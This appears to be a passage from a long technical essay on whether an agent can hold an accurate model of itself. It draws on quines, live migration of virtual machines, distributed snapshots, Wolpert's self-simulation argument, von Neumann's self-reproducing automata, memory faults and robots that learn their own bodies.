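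Many programming languages offer a practical form of this, called reflection. A running program can list its own functions, look up the values of its variables by name, and sometimes fetch the text of the instructions it is executing. Python's standard tool for fetching that text usually reads it from the program's file on disk, so if someone edits the file while the program is running, the tool may return code that the program isn't executing. Reading by reference is accurate only when the reference leads to the copy in use. Some operating systems can also mark code as executable but not readable, and then a program can't read the code even if it has the address.

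### What the source text leaves out

One reader of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* called the regress claim obviously false, arguing that an agent can include an exact description of itself by quining. A second reader replied that a quine prints only source code, not the contents of the registers (the small, fast memory cells inside a processor) and main memory, or the voltages in the circuits.

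The first reader objected that this reply would count against any self-representation, since one could always demand a lower level, down to quarks. This objection has some force, because a description need only be complete at its stated level. The second reader made a better point, which doesn't depend on moving to lower levels. To find out why a neural network failed at a particular task, one probably has to examine the trained network held in memory, and not only the program that defines its artificial neurons and learning rules. The source text may be a small and uninformative part of the agent even at the level of bits.

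Another participant observed that programs can often read their own data as easily as their own code. In Python, an object's methods receive a reference to the object, conventionally named `self`, and can use it to look up the object's variables. A defender of the post granted that an agent may be able to read the state of any small part of itself at any time. On this view, the original claim was about how much the agent can represent at one moment, not what it can find out over time.

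Another reader proposed that a program with no input could recover its past states by simulating itself from the start. The same reader also described how a program could predict its entire future state. The program records how much memory it has, predicts that every bit will be zero, and then erases everything, including itself. The prediction comes true in full, but the agent no longer exists by then. This is a counterexample to the claim that a small description can never determine an agent's entire later state, though it works only because the agent rules out every other possible future by erasing itself.

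The defender also suggested that an AI could build an exact replica outside itself and consult that. The replica would be more like a cheat sheet than a belief, and the defender thought that looking directly at one's own parts would often be more efficient. The replica avoids the regress only if it isn't part of the agent, and where to draw that boundary is partly a choice. If the agent relies on the replica all the time, one could reasonably count it as part of the agent's store, and the agent would then have to describe the replica too.

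Participants in a separate discussion on the same forum argued about the interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions. A short quine that uses a print command doesn't include the code for printing. The reply was that a quine could include this code, and even an entire operating system, but its source file would be several gigabytes. If the program, interpreter and operating system total 4 gigabytes, the quine would be about 8 gigabytes, or less with compression.

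The objector correctly answered that hardware must eventually run the program, since no description executes itself. But this doesn't show that the description has to leave anything out. The text could also include a circuit diagram of the processor, much as the mathematician John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton carries a description of its own construction. The processor has to exist and work, which it can do whether or not the text describes it.

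The objector then raised another form of the regress, in which a map that perfectly copies the territory leaves out the fact that the copy exists, and adding this fact creates another to add. A quine avoids this too, because its rule for producing the quotation already covers the quotation's existence.

### Whether a pointer is a representation

One objection to reading code by reference is that a program's address doesn't indicate anything about what the program does. The address is only the number of the memory cell where the program begins, like a shelf mark that locates a book without summarizing it.

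*Doublemindedness*, a philosophical work on how one set of contents can represent two things, uses the analogy of a cabinet that holds files on the things in a room. The cabinet is also in the room, so it has a file on itself, which contains only the note "see cabinet". This note makes the cabinet a model of itself. Every file still represents something in the room, and now also represents a part of the cabinet.

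On this account, the self-model consists of the note together with everything it points to. The example machine's self-model likewise includes both the ten-bit address and the 256 bits of code it gives access to, without which the address would be useless. Those bits are always in the store, and by the counting result, a complete model can include them without a second copy.

A machine that copies its code into its working state still has to read the copy a few bits at a time, but nobody would say that the copy fails to represent the code for that reason. So the defender of Bensinger's post excludes too much by insisting that access spread over time isn't representation at a moment.

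The advantage of a copy is that the machine can test changes to its code without changing itself. For example, it can change instruction seven in the copy, run the altered version, and see what happens. An agent considering whether to rewrite part of its code may therefore need to copy at least that part, even though it can already read all of it.

An agent might also read a file that contains its exact code and take it for the code of another machine. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, argue that a mental token (a symbol in an agent's reasoning) must have certain motivational properties to represent the agent to itself. If a robot reads that "unit 7" has a low battery, reading this will not make it go to the charger unless something connects "unit 7" with its own actions. Kleene's theorem guarantees that $R$ has the right text, but whoever writes $A$ must supply this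 connection.

### What "smaller than the world" means

Demski and Garrabrant open their survey by arguing that Emmy must be smaller than her environment because she is inside it, and therefore can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. One forum reader rejected the step from "inside" to "smaller" because programs that behave identically can differ enormously in length, so it isn't clear which length is the size of the agent.

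Two noughts-and-crosses programs can make exactly the same moves even if one follows a few short rules and the other works through every possible continuation. Suppose an exact description of a world, including the agent in it, takes 10,000 bytes. The description represents the agent as a 1,000-byte program, $A'$. The real agent runs a different program, $A$, which is 15,000 bytes long and makes the same choices as $A'$ in every situation. $A$ has room for the entire description, and the description contains no nested copy of itself because $A'$ contains no model of the world.

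In this case the agent may not be smaller than the world, since its program is longer than the description of everything, including itself. The agent may not know at first that $A$ and $A'$ are equivalent, and there is no general method for checking whether two programs are equivalent. The reader who raised the objection thought that knowing this would help the agent, but that its model could be exact without it.

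A part can also be harder to describe than the whole that contains it. A single line can specify the list of all 1,000-bit strings, but most strings on the list have no description much shorter than 1,000 bits.

Fenner proves that no program can always find the shortest program that behaves the same way as a given one. This makes it hard to measure an agent by its shortest equivalent, even though that measure might seem better. The proof resembles Chaitin's argument about shortest descriptions, but uses the recursion theorem to give the program its own length for the comparison.

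The objection succeeds against the bare claim that nothing inside a world can hold an exact model of it, but fails if the model has to be exact down to the bits. The 10,000-byte description gets all of the agent's behaviour right but gets its memory wrong, since it has 1,000 bytes of program where the agent has 15,000. And if "size" means the number of states a thing can be in, a part of a finite world can't be larger than the world. So Demski and Garrabrant's use of "smaller" is defensible at the level of detail they seem to have in mind.

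### An agent that cannot address its own code

The method that uses few resources fails for an agent that cannot read its own program. A large language model, the kind of network behind AI chatbots, is such an agent when it works without outside tools. Its code consists of a fairly short program and a huge list of numbers called parameters, which the developer sets through training. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

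Suppose an open-weight model in 2026, one whose parameters anyone can download, has a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. At one byte each, the parameters take up a trillion bytes. If the model distinguishes 131,072 different tokens, each token takes 17 bits to specify, so a full window holds 17 million bits, or about 2.1 million bytes. The parameters take up about 470,000 times as many bytes as the window can hold, and still about 235,000 times as many if each parameter takes half a byte.

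(While it runs, the model also keeps intermediate results for each token, and these can take up far more memory than the tokens do. But the model computes them from the tokens and the parameters, so they don't make room for a longer text.)

Compression is unlikely to close a gap of this size. Engineers often round a model's parameters from two bytes to half a byte, which makes the model four times smaller but also slightly changes it. In principle, one could instead describe the parameters by giving the training program, the training text and every random choice made during training. But the training text of a large model usually runs to trillions of tokens, so this description wouldn't fit in the window either.

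The hardware reads the model's parameters to produce every word of output, but the network has no operation that takes an address and returns the parameter stored there. So the model uses its code without being able to inspect it, much as people use their neurons.

Developers can change this by giving the model a tool that reads files. If the tool can read the parameter file, a 40-bit address is enough to pick out any one of the trillion numbers. To read them all, the model would have to fill its context window about 470,000 times, even with the most compact encoding, and each new windowful would replace the one before. The program that runs the network would probably fit in the window with plenty of room left over, but as the forum reader said about neural networks, that program explains little about a particular network's behavior.

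## Keeping the model up to date

An agent may have enough room to store a description of its working state and still never hold an accurate one, because the state keeps changing and writing the description also changes the state.

Suppose the example machine can write to only one place in its store per step, and keeps a note of a counter's value. Updating both the counter and the note from 57 to 58 takes two writes, so they disagree for at least one step, whichever is updated first.

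The machine can work around this problem by reading the note together with the marker for its next instruction. Between the two writes, the marker is always at the same place in the program, so the rule for reading the note can be "if the marker is at instruction nine, add one to the note". But then the marker is part of the model, and the rule is more complicated.

### A description that contains itself

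Let $m$ be the contents of the part of the store that holds the model, and $e$ the contents of everything else. Let $d(e, m)$ be the correct description of a store that contains both. The model is current when

$$m = d(e, m).$$

A solution $m$ is called a fixed point because putting $m$ into the function returns $m$. The model $m$ appears on both sides of the equation because writing the model changes the store it describes.

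Sometimes no value of the model is correct. Suppose the model is a single bit that should be 1 if the whole store, including that bit, contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the rest of the store has an odd number of ones, writing 0 leaves the total odd, so the bit should be 1, and writing 1 makes the total even, so the bit should be 0. If the rest has an even number of ones, either value is correct. The machine can therefore make a correct model possible by flipping an unused bit elsewhere in the store.

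$d$ maps each pattern the model region could hold to the pattern it should hold. A true model exists if at least one pattern maps to itself. If the description has to be a word-for-word copy of the whole store, no pattern maps to itself, because $m$ would have to be as long as $m$ and $e$ together.

A solution always exists if the description covers only $e$ and fits in the model region. The equation is then $m = d(e)$, and writing the model no longer changes what it should contain. The description leaves out the model region, but the machine loses no information about that region because it can read it directly.

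Even then, $e$ keeps changing, so the machine needs a new $m$ at every step. A model that takes 50 steps to compute is 50 steps old when it is finished.

### Copying a machine while it runs

Engineers who run data centres have a similar problem. A virtual machine is a complete computer, with its own operating system, that runs as software on a physical one. Engineers often want to move it to other hardware without interrupting the people using it, so they have to copy its memory while it is changing.

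*Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (Clark, Fraser and colleagues, 2005) describes software that copies a running virtual machine's memory in rounds. The first round copies all of the memory, in 4-kilobyte blocks called pages. Each later round copies the pages that changed during the previous round.

Suppose the machine has 1 GB of memory, the network carries 1 GB per second, and 0.2 GB of memory changes each second. The first round takes 1 second, during which 0.2 GB changes. Copying that takes 0.2 seconds, during which another 0.04 GB changes. The rounds add up to

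$$1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.2} = 1.25 \text{ seconds}.$$

But this is the sum of infinitely many rounds, and after any finite number of them, some memory has changed since it was copied. After five rounds, about 320 kilobytes are out of date. To finish the copy, the software has to pause the machine, in this case for about a third of a millisecond.

The rounds shrink only if memory changes more slowly than the software copies it. Clark and colleagues wrote a test program that changed one word in every page. This made pages out of date at 320 gigabits per second, far faster than their network could carry them.

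The arithmetic also assumes that changes come at a steady rate, which is too optimistic. Every workload that Clark and colleagues studied had a small set of "hot" pages that the machine rewrote constantly. Some of these pages changed at least as fast as the software could send them, so the software had to wait and copy them during the pause.

In one test, the software moved a heavily loaded web server with 800 MB of memory. The first round took 54 seconds and copied 677 MB, and the next two copied 127 MB and 39 MB. When the software paused the server, 18 MB remained to be copied, and the pause lasted 210 milliseconds. A server with a simpler load paused for 165 milliseconds, and a small game server paused for 60. A machine running a program that wrote constantly to 256 MB of memory had to stop for 3.5 seconds.

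Those figures are from 2005 hardware, but copying everything during a pause is still slow. *XMPIaaS* (2026) describes a system that moves parts of a running scientific program between computers by stopping, copying and restarting them. Stopping, saving and restarting four such parts took 0.3 to 6.2 seconds, depending on the program. Sending the data accounted for 60 to 92 percent of the total time, which implies interruptions of roughly 4 to 16 seconds.

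### Storing the copy inside the machine

The rounds of copying in live migration shrink partly because the copy goes to another computer. If the machine stores the copy in its own memory, every write to the copy also changes the machine.

With the same numbers, the first round writes 1 GB into the model region while 0.2 GB changes elsewhere. If the model has to cover its own region too, the next round has 1.2 GB to copy, and the one after that has 1.44 GB. The rounds grow until each one covers the whole memory. Even if nothing else in the machine changes, every round takes as long as the one before, because each round's writes are the next round's changes. (This ignores the fact that the copy wouldn't fit.)

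Exempting the model region brings back the original series, with a total of 1.25 seconds and a short pause. The machine must also exempt the copying program's working state, such as the address it has reached and its list of changed pages, because this state keeps changing while the program copies.

Clark and colleagues ran into this second difficulty when they built a version in which the operating system moves itself to another computer. Nothing outside the operating system can pause it, and it "must continue to run in order to transfer its final state". In the first stage of their solution, the operating system stops everything except the copying program, goes through the list of changed pages one last time, and sets aside a copy of any page that changes during this scan. In the second stage, it sends those copies and ignores any further changes. The other computer therefore receives a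 usable state of the system, but not its exact state when the copying ends.

*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) proves that a small device can measure its own memory without this kind of disturbance. The device computes a short fingerprint of its memory, which a remote computer can use to check the device's software. During the measurement, the processor can write only to its scratch space and the place where it stores the result, and the fingerprint covers neither. The design also blocks other components from writing to memory, and the device resets if anything interrupts the measurement. The fingerprint therefore matches the measured memory when the measurement ends, although the device may change that memory a moment later.

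### What each way of staying current costs

An agent that exempts its model and its copying program can pause everything else, update the model, and resume. The model is accurate when the pause ends, but the next step of ordinary work may make it outdated. If the agent in the example works for one second and then pauses to copy the 0.2 GB that changed, it spends a sixth of its time on pauses. More frequent pauses keep the model more current but usually take more time in total, because a memory page that changes a hundred times between two pauses needs copying only once.

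Whether a pause matters depends on how quickly the agent has to react. *Seamless Transitions* (2025), a review of live migration, considers even a complete stop acceptable if it is shorter than the response time users require. Another option is to slow the agent instead of stopping it. Clark and colleagues did this by making any program that changed too many memory pages wait.

A pause can also make other records false. According to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*, when Google pauses a virtual machine, the machine's clock appears to jump forward by up to 5 seconds. If the machine had stored a note that a message arrived two seconds ago, the note would be wrong when the machine resumed.

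A mirror avoids pauses. In most digital circuits, all the memory cells update together at each tick of a clock. If a designer wires each cell of the mirror to the same input as its original, both change at the same tick. If the mirror took its value from the original instead, it would always be one tick late. A model wired to the same inputs is current in the strictest sense, because it is true at every tick. The mirror takes up half the working state and needs extra wiring and power. Software can do the same on a small scale by packing a value and its copy into one memory word, which the processor writes in a single step.

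An agent can use far fewer resources by marking a snapshot with its time. "The counter stood at 57 at step 100" will still be true at step 101 and at every later step. The snapshot is current only in the sense that it is true when the agent holds it, since the agent can't work out its present state from it. This is often enough, for example when an agent wants to know why it failed at a task an hour ago.

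The agent can also track which parts of the snapshot are out of date and rely on the rest. In the example, at least 80 percent of a one-second-old snapshot is still correct. Live migration software tracks changes with one bit per memory page, which takes only about 30 kilobytes for 1 GB of memory.

With a log, the agent keeps the new values as well. It starts from a snapshot and adds an entry for every change, so the latest entry for a cell gives its present value, except briefly before a new change is logged. The earlier entries let the agent reconstruct its state at any moment since the snapshot. But at 0.2 GB per second, the changes alone would fill a 1 GB log in five seconds. The agent would then have to merge old entries into the snapshot and lose their history. The log also can't record every change to itself, because each entry would need another entry.

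Finally, the agent can read each part of itself when needed instead of keeping a copy. This takes almost no space, and each value is correct when it is read. But if the agent reads a thousand cells one after another, each value comes from a different moment.

### States that never existed

Values read at different moments may form a state that the agent was never in. Suppose a machine has two counters that always add up to 10, and it can change both in a single step. It reads 7 from the first counter. Before it reads the second, it moves 2 from the first to the second, so both stand at 5. It then reads 5 from the second counter, and its two readings add up to 12.

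Investigators who copy the memory of a suspect's running computer often get errors of this kind. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) explains three standards for such copies. A copy is correct if it contains what was in memory, and atomic if it shows no effects without their causes. Its integrity depends on how much the copying changed the memory.

A computer's page tables record where each program's data is. If they change after the investigator has copied them but before the copying reaches the data, the copy may assign data to the wrong program. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025) cites a finding that this is common on computers that are heavily loaded or have more than 8 GB of memory, and adds that such errors don't always show up in analysis. The risk is greater on machines with several processors, according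 to *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025), because several programs can change memory at once.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives a method for recording a consistent state of a system without stopping the system. The system consists of processes that share neither memory nor a clock and send each other messages along channels. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing migrating birds that fill a sky too wide for one picture. The photographers have to piece together several pictures taken at different times, and they can't make the birds hold still.

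In their example, two processes, $p$ and $q$, pass a single token back and forth. Recording $p$ while it has the token, and the channel just after $p$ has sent it, produces a combined record with two tokens. Recording the channel before $p$ sends the token, and $p$ afterwards, produces a record with none.

Chandy and Lamport prevent this with a special message, which has no effect on the system's ordinary work:

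- A process that records its state sends the special message along each of its outgoing channels, before it sends anything else.
- A process that receives the special message, and hasn't yet recorded its state, does so at once. It records the channel on which the message came as empty.
- If it has already recorded its state, it records the channel as containing whatever arrived on it between that recording and the special message.

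Suppose $p$ records itself while it has the token. Then $p$ must send the special message before the token. Channels deliver messages in order, so $q$ receives the special message first and records that it has no token and that the channel is empty. The full record shows one token, in $p$.

The recorded state may still be one that the system never passed through. In another of their examples, $p$ records its state and then sends a message to $q$. Next, $q$ sends a message to $p$ before receiving the special message and recording its own state. The record shows $q$ after it sent its message and $p$ before it sent its own, although $p$ sent first.

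But neither message affected the sending of the other, so they could have been sent in the opposite order, and the system would then have passed through the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport prove that, in general, the system could have gone from its state when the recording began to the recorded state, and from there to its state when the recording ended.

An agent made of many parts can use such a record to learn some facts about its present state, if those facts stay true once they become true. One example is a deadlock, in which all the parts are waiting for one another and none will ever move again. If the record shows a deadlock, the agent is in one when the recording ends. If the record shows no deadlock, there was none when the recording began, but there may be one by the end. For facts that can become false again, such as the location of the token, the agent can't tell from the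 record what is true now.

The method also leaves out its own records, because it captures only the state of the system's ordinary work, without the special messages or the stored results.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a computation running on some computer. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether that computer could be part of the universe it simulates. Such a computer would have to compute its own working state along with everything else.

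Wolpert considers universes that change in discrete steps and have two parts, a computer and its environment. The environment has finitely many states, but the computer can add memory whenever it needs to. Wolpert assumes that the computer can run any program, and that some program can compute the state of the whole universe at any later step from its starting state.

Let $g(\Delta t, w, n)$ be the state of the universe after $\Delta t$ steps if the environment starts in state $w$ and the computer starts with the program $n$. To simulate its own universe, the computer has to calculate $g$ with its own program in the place of $n$. The recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program $n^*$ that does this:

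$$n^*(w) = g(\Delta t, w, n^*).$$

Given the starting state of the environment, $n^*$ computes the complete state of the universe after $\Delta t$ steps, including the contents of the computer's own memory. It always finishes in finite time, despite the apparent regress of simulations within simulations.

However, it always finishes later than step $\Delta t$. Wolpert requires the computer to stop when it has its answer and to keep only the answer in memory. If it finished by step $\Delta t$, its memory at that step, $n$, would be a description of the environment's state $w$ together with $n$ itself:

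$$n = \langle w, n \rangle.$$

This is the problem of the word-for-word copy again, and it has no solution because the description would have to be longer than itself. The computer can therefore finish describing the state of its whole universe at a given step only after that step has passed.

The proof works only if the answer must be a full written copy of both the environment and the memory. If the answer could describe only the environment, and the memory could be read directly, the equation would have a solution and the proof would no longer show that a delay is necessary.

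One of Wolpert's examples relies partly on direct reading. The computer stores the environment's starting state and then only counts until step $\Delta t$. At that point it keeps what is in its memory and adds a record of its processor's current state. It then calculates the environment's state at step $\Delta t$ and stores that too. Its memory now describes the full state of the universe at step $\Delta t$, and most of the description of its earlier memory is simply the original contents, still in place. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating, since the computer does all the simulation after step $\Delta t$ has passed.

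In another version, the computer repeats the procedure forever. By time $t_2$ it has a description of the universe at $t_1$, by $t_3$ a description of the universe at $t_2$, and so on. It skips the moments in between and, like Tristram Shandy writing his autobiography, always has more to record. Each description also contains the previous one, so the computer's memory has to keep growing. An agent with fixed memory would run out of room after a finite number of rounds.

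Wolpert leaves open how long the delay must be relative to $\Delta t$, so a computer that simulates its own universe might be one step or billions of steps behind.

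## Describing the hardware

An agent's source text and memory contents do not include its physical parts, such as its processor, memory chips and perhaps wheels or arms. In the 1940s John von Neumann asked whether a machine can build a copy of itself, and worked out how a machine could still carry a complete design of its own body. His lectures and an unfinished manuscript on the question appeared after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), edited by Arthur Burks.

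A machine that builds another needs a full description of the other machine as well as the means to build it, so the builder should always be the more complicated of the two. This is a reason to think that no machine can hold a complete description of its own hardware.

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, muscles and devices that weld or cut. A chain of parts, which works like a punched tape, can hold the design of any machine $X$. He wrote this tape as $\varphi(X)$. His machine has three units:

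- The constructor, $A$, reads a tape $\varphi(X)$ and builds $X$, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, $B$, turns one tape into two identical tapes, whatever is on it.
- The controller, $C$, first has $B$ copy the tape and then has $A$ build $X$ from one of the copies. Finally, it attaches the other copy to $X$ and cuts both loose.

Now suppose the tape describes the three units themselves. The machine is then

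$$(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C),$$

and it builds another $A+B+C$ with the same tape attached. This isn't circular, because all three units work for any $X$, and one can design them before deciding what to put on the tape.

The machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as data to copy, just as a quine uses its template twice. The tape describes the three units but doesn't describe itself. It doesn't need to, since the copier reproduces it without interpreting it. (In the simplest version, the parent uses up one copy and gives away the other, so it ends up with no description of itself. Burks points out that a third copy would solve this.)

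Von Neumann later moved the machine to an infinite grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, where he could count the cells a description takes up. He described a body by listing the state of every cell in a rectangle around it. For a body of 10 by 10 cells, the list and its punctuation take up at least 212 cells, so the body can't contain its own list. But a copier of fixed size can copy a list of any length, so the list can be attached to the outside of the body.

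The figure of 212 cells depends on listing every cell separately, but real hardware is regular enough to describe more compactly. A memory chip repeats one small circuit billions of times, so a description of its design can consist of that circuit, the number of repetitions and the wiring around them. An agent with a large store can probably hold its own circuit diagram with plenty of room to spare.

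### What the tape leaves out

The tape describes the machine as built, before it starts running. In Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), the constructor reads the description of an inactive group of cells, builds the group, and then activates it with a starting signal. Once the new machine is active, its cells change state and the tape no longer matches them.

A machine could instead examine itself and record what it finds. Von Neumann decided against this because examining a cell means sending signals into it and observing the response. In a running machine, those signals could activate other parts and change what it was examining. He also suspected that self-examination would lead to logical paradoxes, though he didn't prove it.

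The tape can also be wrong about the body's design. Von Neumann considered what happens if one element of the machine changes at random. If the change is in the constructor, the tape still describes the constructor as it was. If the change is on the tape, the tape misdescribes the machine that carries it but may correctly describe that machine's offspring. The machine can't find either mistake by reading the tape alone.

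Von Neumann also took the elementary parts for granted. He didn't ask how atoms and molecules make up a muscle or a switch, and admitted that this threw "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. His tape is therefore a complete description only down to the level of those parts.

### One design, many devices

Chips of the same model share a design, but some are defective. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, which means a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result.

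These defects don't appear in any blueprint, and some develop after the chip leaves the factory. Google returned some defective chips to their manufacturers for analysis, and 29 percent failed tests they had previously passed. The manufacturers couldn't reproduce the fault in another 36 percent. A defect may show up only at a certain voltage, clock speed or temperature, or when the chip is in a particular internal state, so the same chip can pass a test and later fail it.

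In Google's tests, a typical processor known to cause silent corruption gave 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. If the errors came at a steady rate, a three-day test would catch such a chip about 6 percent of the time. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use found 12 percent of the machines with defective chips, and Google found the rest once they were in use.

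An agent that knows its circuit diagram perfectly could still be wrong about what its processor will do. It has to measure its hardware's physical condition and keep measuring for as long as the hardware can change.

### Memory that checks itself

Most servers have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. Suppose the data are four bits, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The memory adds three check bits, each chosen to make the number of ones in its group even. The first group is $a$, $b$, $d$ and the first check bit, the second is $a$, $c$, $d$ and the second check bit, and the third is $b$, $c$, $d$ and the third check bit.

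If $a$ flips, the first and second groups become odd and the third stays even. If $d$ flips, all three become odd. Each single flip produces a different pattern, so the memory can locate the wrong bit and flip it back.

Two flips can cause a wrong correction. If $a$ and $b$ both flip, the second and third groups become odd, which is also the pattern for a flip in $c$. The memory would then flip $c$, leaving three wrong bits. One more check bit, covering all the other bits, prevents this by showing that the number of flips was even. Engineers call this scheme single-error correction with double-error detection, or SEC-DED.

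The memory normally makes these checks when a program reads the data, so errors could build up in cells that programs rarely read. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024) describes a supercomputer in Barcelona that also had a "patrol scrubber", a mechanism that regularly checks every location in memory. In about two years, the machine detected 4.5 million errors that it could correct and 71 that it couldn't.

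A single fault can cause many errors, because a broken cell may give a wrong value each time a program reads it. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) counted faults rather than errors. Their corrigendum to *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* reports about 72 faults per billion hours of operation for one manufacturer's memory chips and 96 for another's. At these rates, one chip would average more than a thousand years between faults, but a data centre with 100,000 chips would have a new fault every four to six days.

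About 23 percent of the faults affected more than one bit. SEC-DED would leave 17 to 23 faults per billion hours that can cause uncorrectable errors. Chipkill, a stronger code designed to survive the failure of an entire memory chip, would leave none, as long as each fault is confined to one chip.

These rates suggest that knowledge of physical faults can stay current much longer than knowledge of the working state, where a note about a counter can be false one step later. If a perfect test found no faults in one of these chips today, the chip would have about a 99.9 percent chance of developing none over the next year.

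The logs can also be misread. Beigi and colleagues corrected their original study because a bug in decoding the logged addresses made some errors in one memory column look like errors in two. The study had therefore overstated how many faults affected several bits.

Error correction can also leave the agent knowing less about its hardware. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, over 855 days. The processors corrected single-bit errors automatically, and the logs did not include these errors. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes newer memory that corrects many errors inside the memory chip, before the rest of the computer can detect them. This protects the data but removes an early sign that a cell is wearing out.

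For more serious errors, the processors that Cui and colleagues studied can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare and log the change. This log is a small hardware self-model. It contains facts about one device that aren't in the design, and the device uses it to avoid its own broken parts.

Even Chipkill checks only whether the memory returns the data that was written to it. If a faulty processor adds 2 and 2, gets 5 and stores the 5 correctly, the memory check will pass.

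### The tester is hardware too

To find faults outside the memory, the machine can run a program whose correct result it has stored and compare the output with that result. But the machine uses the same processor to compare them, and a faulty processor may get the comparison wrong.

A memory test may also be unable to check the memory it runs from. Boixaderas and colleagues also analysed errors from a second computer in Barcelona, whose memory had no error correction. On each of its 1,080 nodes, a program wrote known values into memory and later checked whether they had changed. It could use only about 3 of the 4 gigabytes on each node, because the operating system and other software needed the rest. The program presumably ran from that remaining memory, so it couldn't test it. It also had to wait until a node was idle.

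A machine could move the program to memory it has already tested, then test the original location. This would eventually cover every cell, but never all of them at once.

Running the same calculation on two processors can help a machine detect processor faults. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three processors, the machine can take a majority vote. The circuit that counts the votes could also fail, but it can be much simpler than the processors, so there is less to go wrong. Mitra and colleagues note that duplicating hardware this way uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary data centres.

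Adding testers makes an undetected fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. If one processor in a thousand is defective and defects are independent, both processors are defective in about one pair in a million. But two chips from the same factory may well share a defect, and then they could give the same wrong answer.

The parts that manage the hardware may also be less reliable than the parts that do the computing. In Cui and colleagues' study, the most vulnerable hardware component was a small processor that handles control tasks for the graphics processor. In one incident, its failure disabled the graphics processor, and recovery took 23 hours. In another, a memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

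In von Neumann's day, engineers designed computers to stop at the first error. An engineer could then divide the machine in two, find which part had made the error, and repeat. With a million parts, about twenty divisions are enough to find one fault, but the method fails when there are many faults. Von Neumann contrasted this with living things, which keep working despite errors and bypass damaged parts. He thought this probably required them to observe and reorganise themselves, which the computers of his time couldn't do.

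### More physical detail than the store can hold

An agent could learn more about its hardware from better tests, but it still couldn't record its complete physical state. A memory cell in a digital machine can be in many physical conditions that all count as a 1. Suppose two possible physical states of the machine's memory differ by a single electron in one cell, but every bit is the same in both. By the general counting result, the machine can't use any record made of those bits to determine which state it is in.

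This holds even if the machine uses very little of its memory, because empty cells have physical conditions too. It would fail only if the bits determined every physical detail, which they don't in any real memory.

The missing information is also far more than the store can hold. The main memory of most computers keeps each bit as an electric charge on a tiny capacitor. With roughly realistic values of 10 femtofarads and one volt, the capacitor holds a charge of $10^{-14}$ coulombs. One electron carries $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs, so this is about 62,000 electrons.

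Recording a number between 0 and 62,000 takes 16 bits. If the example machine used this kind of memory, its whole 1,024-bit store could record the exact charge of only 64 cells, with no room left for the program. Writing the records would also change the charge in the cells that hold them.

A complete description of the hardware includes its atoms as well as its electrons. A cube of silicon 20 nanometres across contains about 400,000 atoms, each with a position and a motion, and a memory cell is usually larger than this cube.

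The argument also applies to cells that store more than one bit. Some memory chips distinguish sixteen levels of charge and so hold four bits per cell, but each level covers a range of charges, and the chip does not record differences within that range. The argument would fail only if the machine could distinguish every physical condition a cell can be in.

Digital machines are reliable largely because small differences in their physical state don't change their digital values. Von Neumann pointed out that vacuum tubes, the switches in early computers, have continuous properties, but engineers run them so that they respond in an all-or-none way. Memory cells have a similar margin. A cell can lose a few thousand electrons and still hold its bit, so the machine has no record of the loss.

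An agent rarely needs that much detail. It mostly needs to know where its hardware differs from the design in ways that affect what it does, and recording this can take very little space. For example, if one cell in a million is faulty in a trillion-bit store, a list of the faulty cells has a million 40-bit entries and takes up 0.004 percent of the store.

### Robots that learn their own shape

A robot's body is easier to examine than a memory cell, because moving it produces evidence about its shape. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that learned its shape this way, without starting from a description of how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two sensors for the tilt of its body.

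The robot first made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated 15 simulated bodies that might explain the result. Next, it searched for a movement for which the simulations' predictions differed as much as possible. The robot made that movement, and the program used the new data to improve the simulations. After 16 rounds, the program used the best simulation to work out a way of walking.

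The researchers ran this procedure 30 times and compared it with two others that used the same number of movements but chose them at random. The robot was more likely to arrive at the right arrangement of limbs when it chose its movements to settle disagreements. It had no way to check directly whether its model was right, but models that agreed with one another tended to be more accurate. (The correlation was only moderate, at about 0.43.)

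When the lower part of one leg broke off, the robot resumed the procedure from its best model, found that the leg was shorter, and worked out a new way to walk. The search was easier this time because the researchers fixed the arrangement of limbs and let only their sizes change. A robot that had to consider every kind of damage would have much more to search through.

Later work by Lipson's group relies less on guesses about how the limbs connect. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a model that takes the robot's state and a point in space and returns whether the body occupies that point. The robot can look up any part of its shape without storing a full picture for each posture. The model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace, or about a centimetre in a workspace a metre across. It also helped the robot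 locate damage and recover from it.

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), also from Lipson's group, tested how much new data such a model needs after damage. The researchers bent a real robot arm and retrained its self-model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new samples. After retraining, the predicted shape shifted towards the arm's bent shape.

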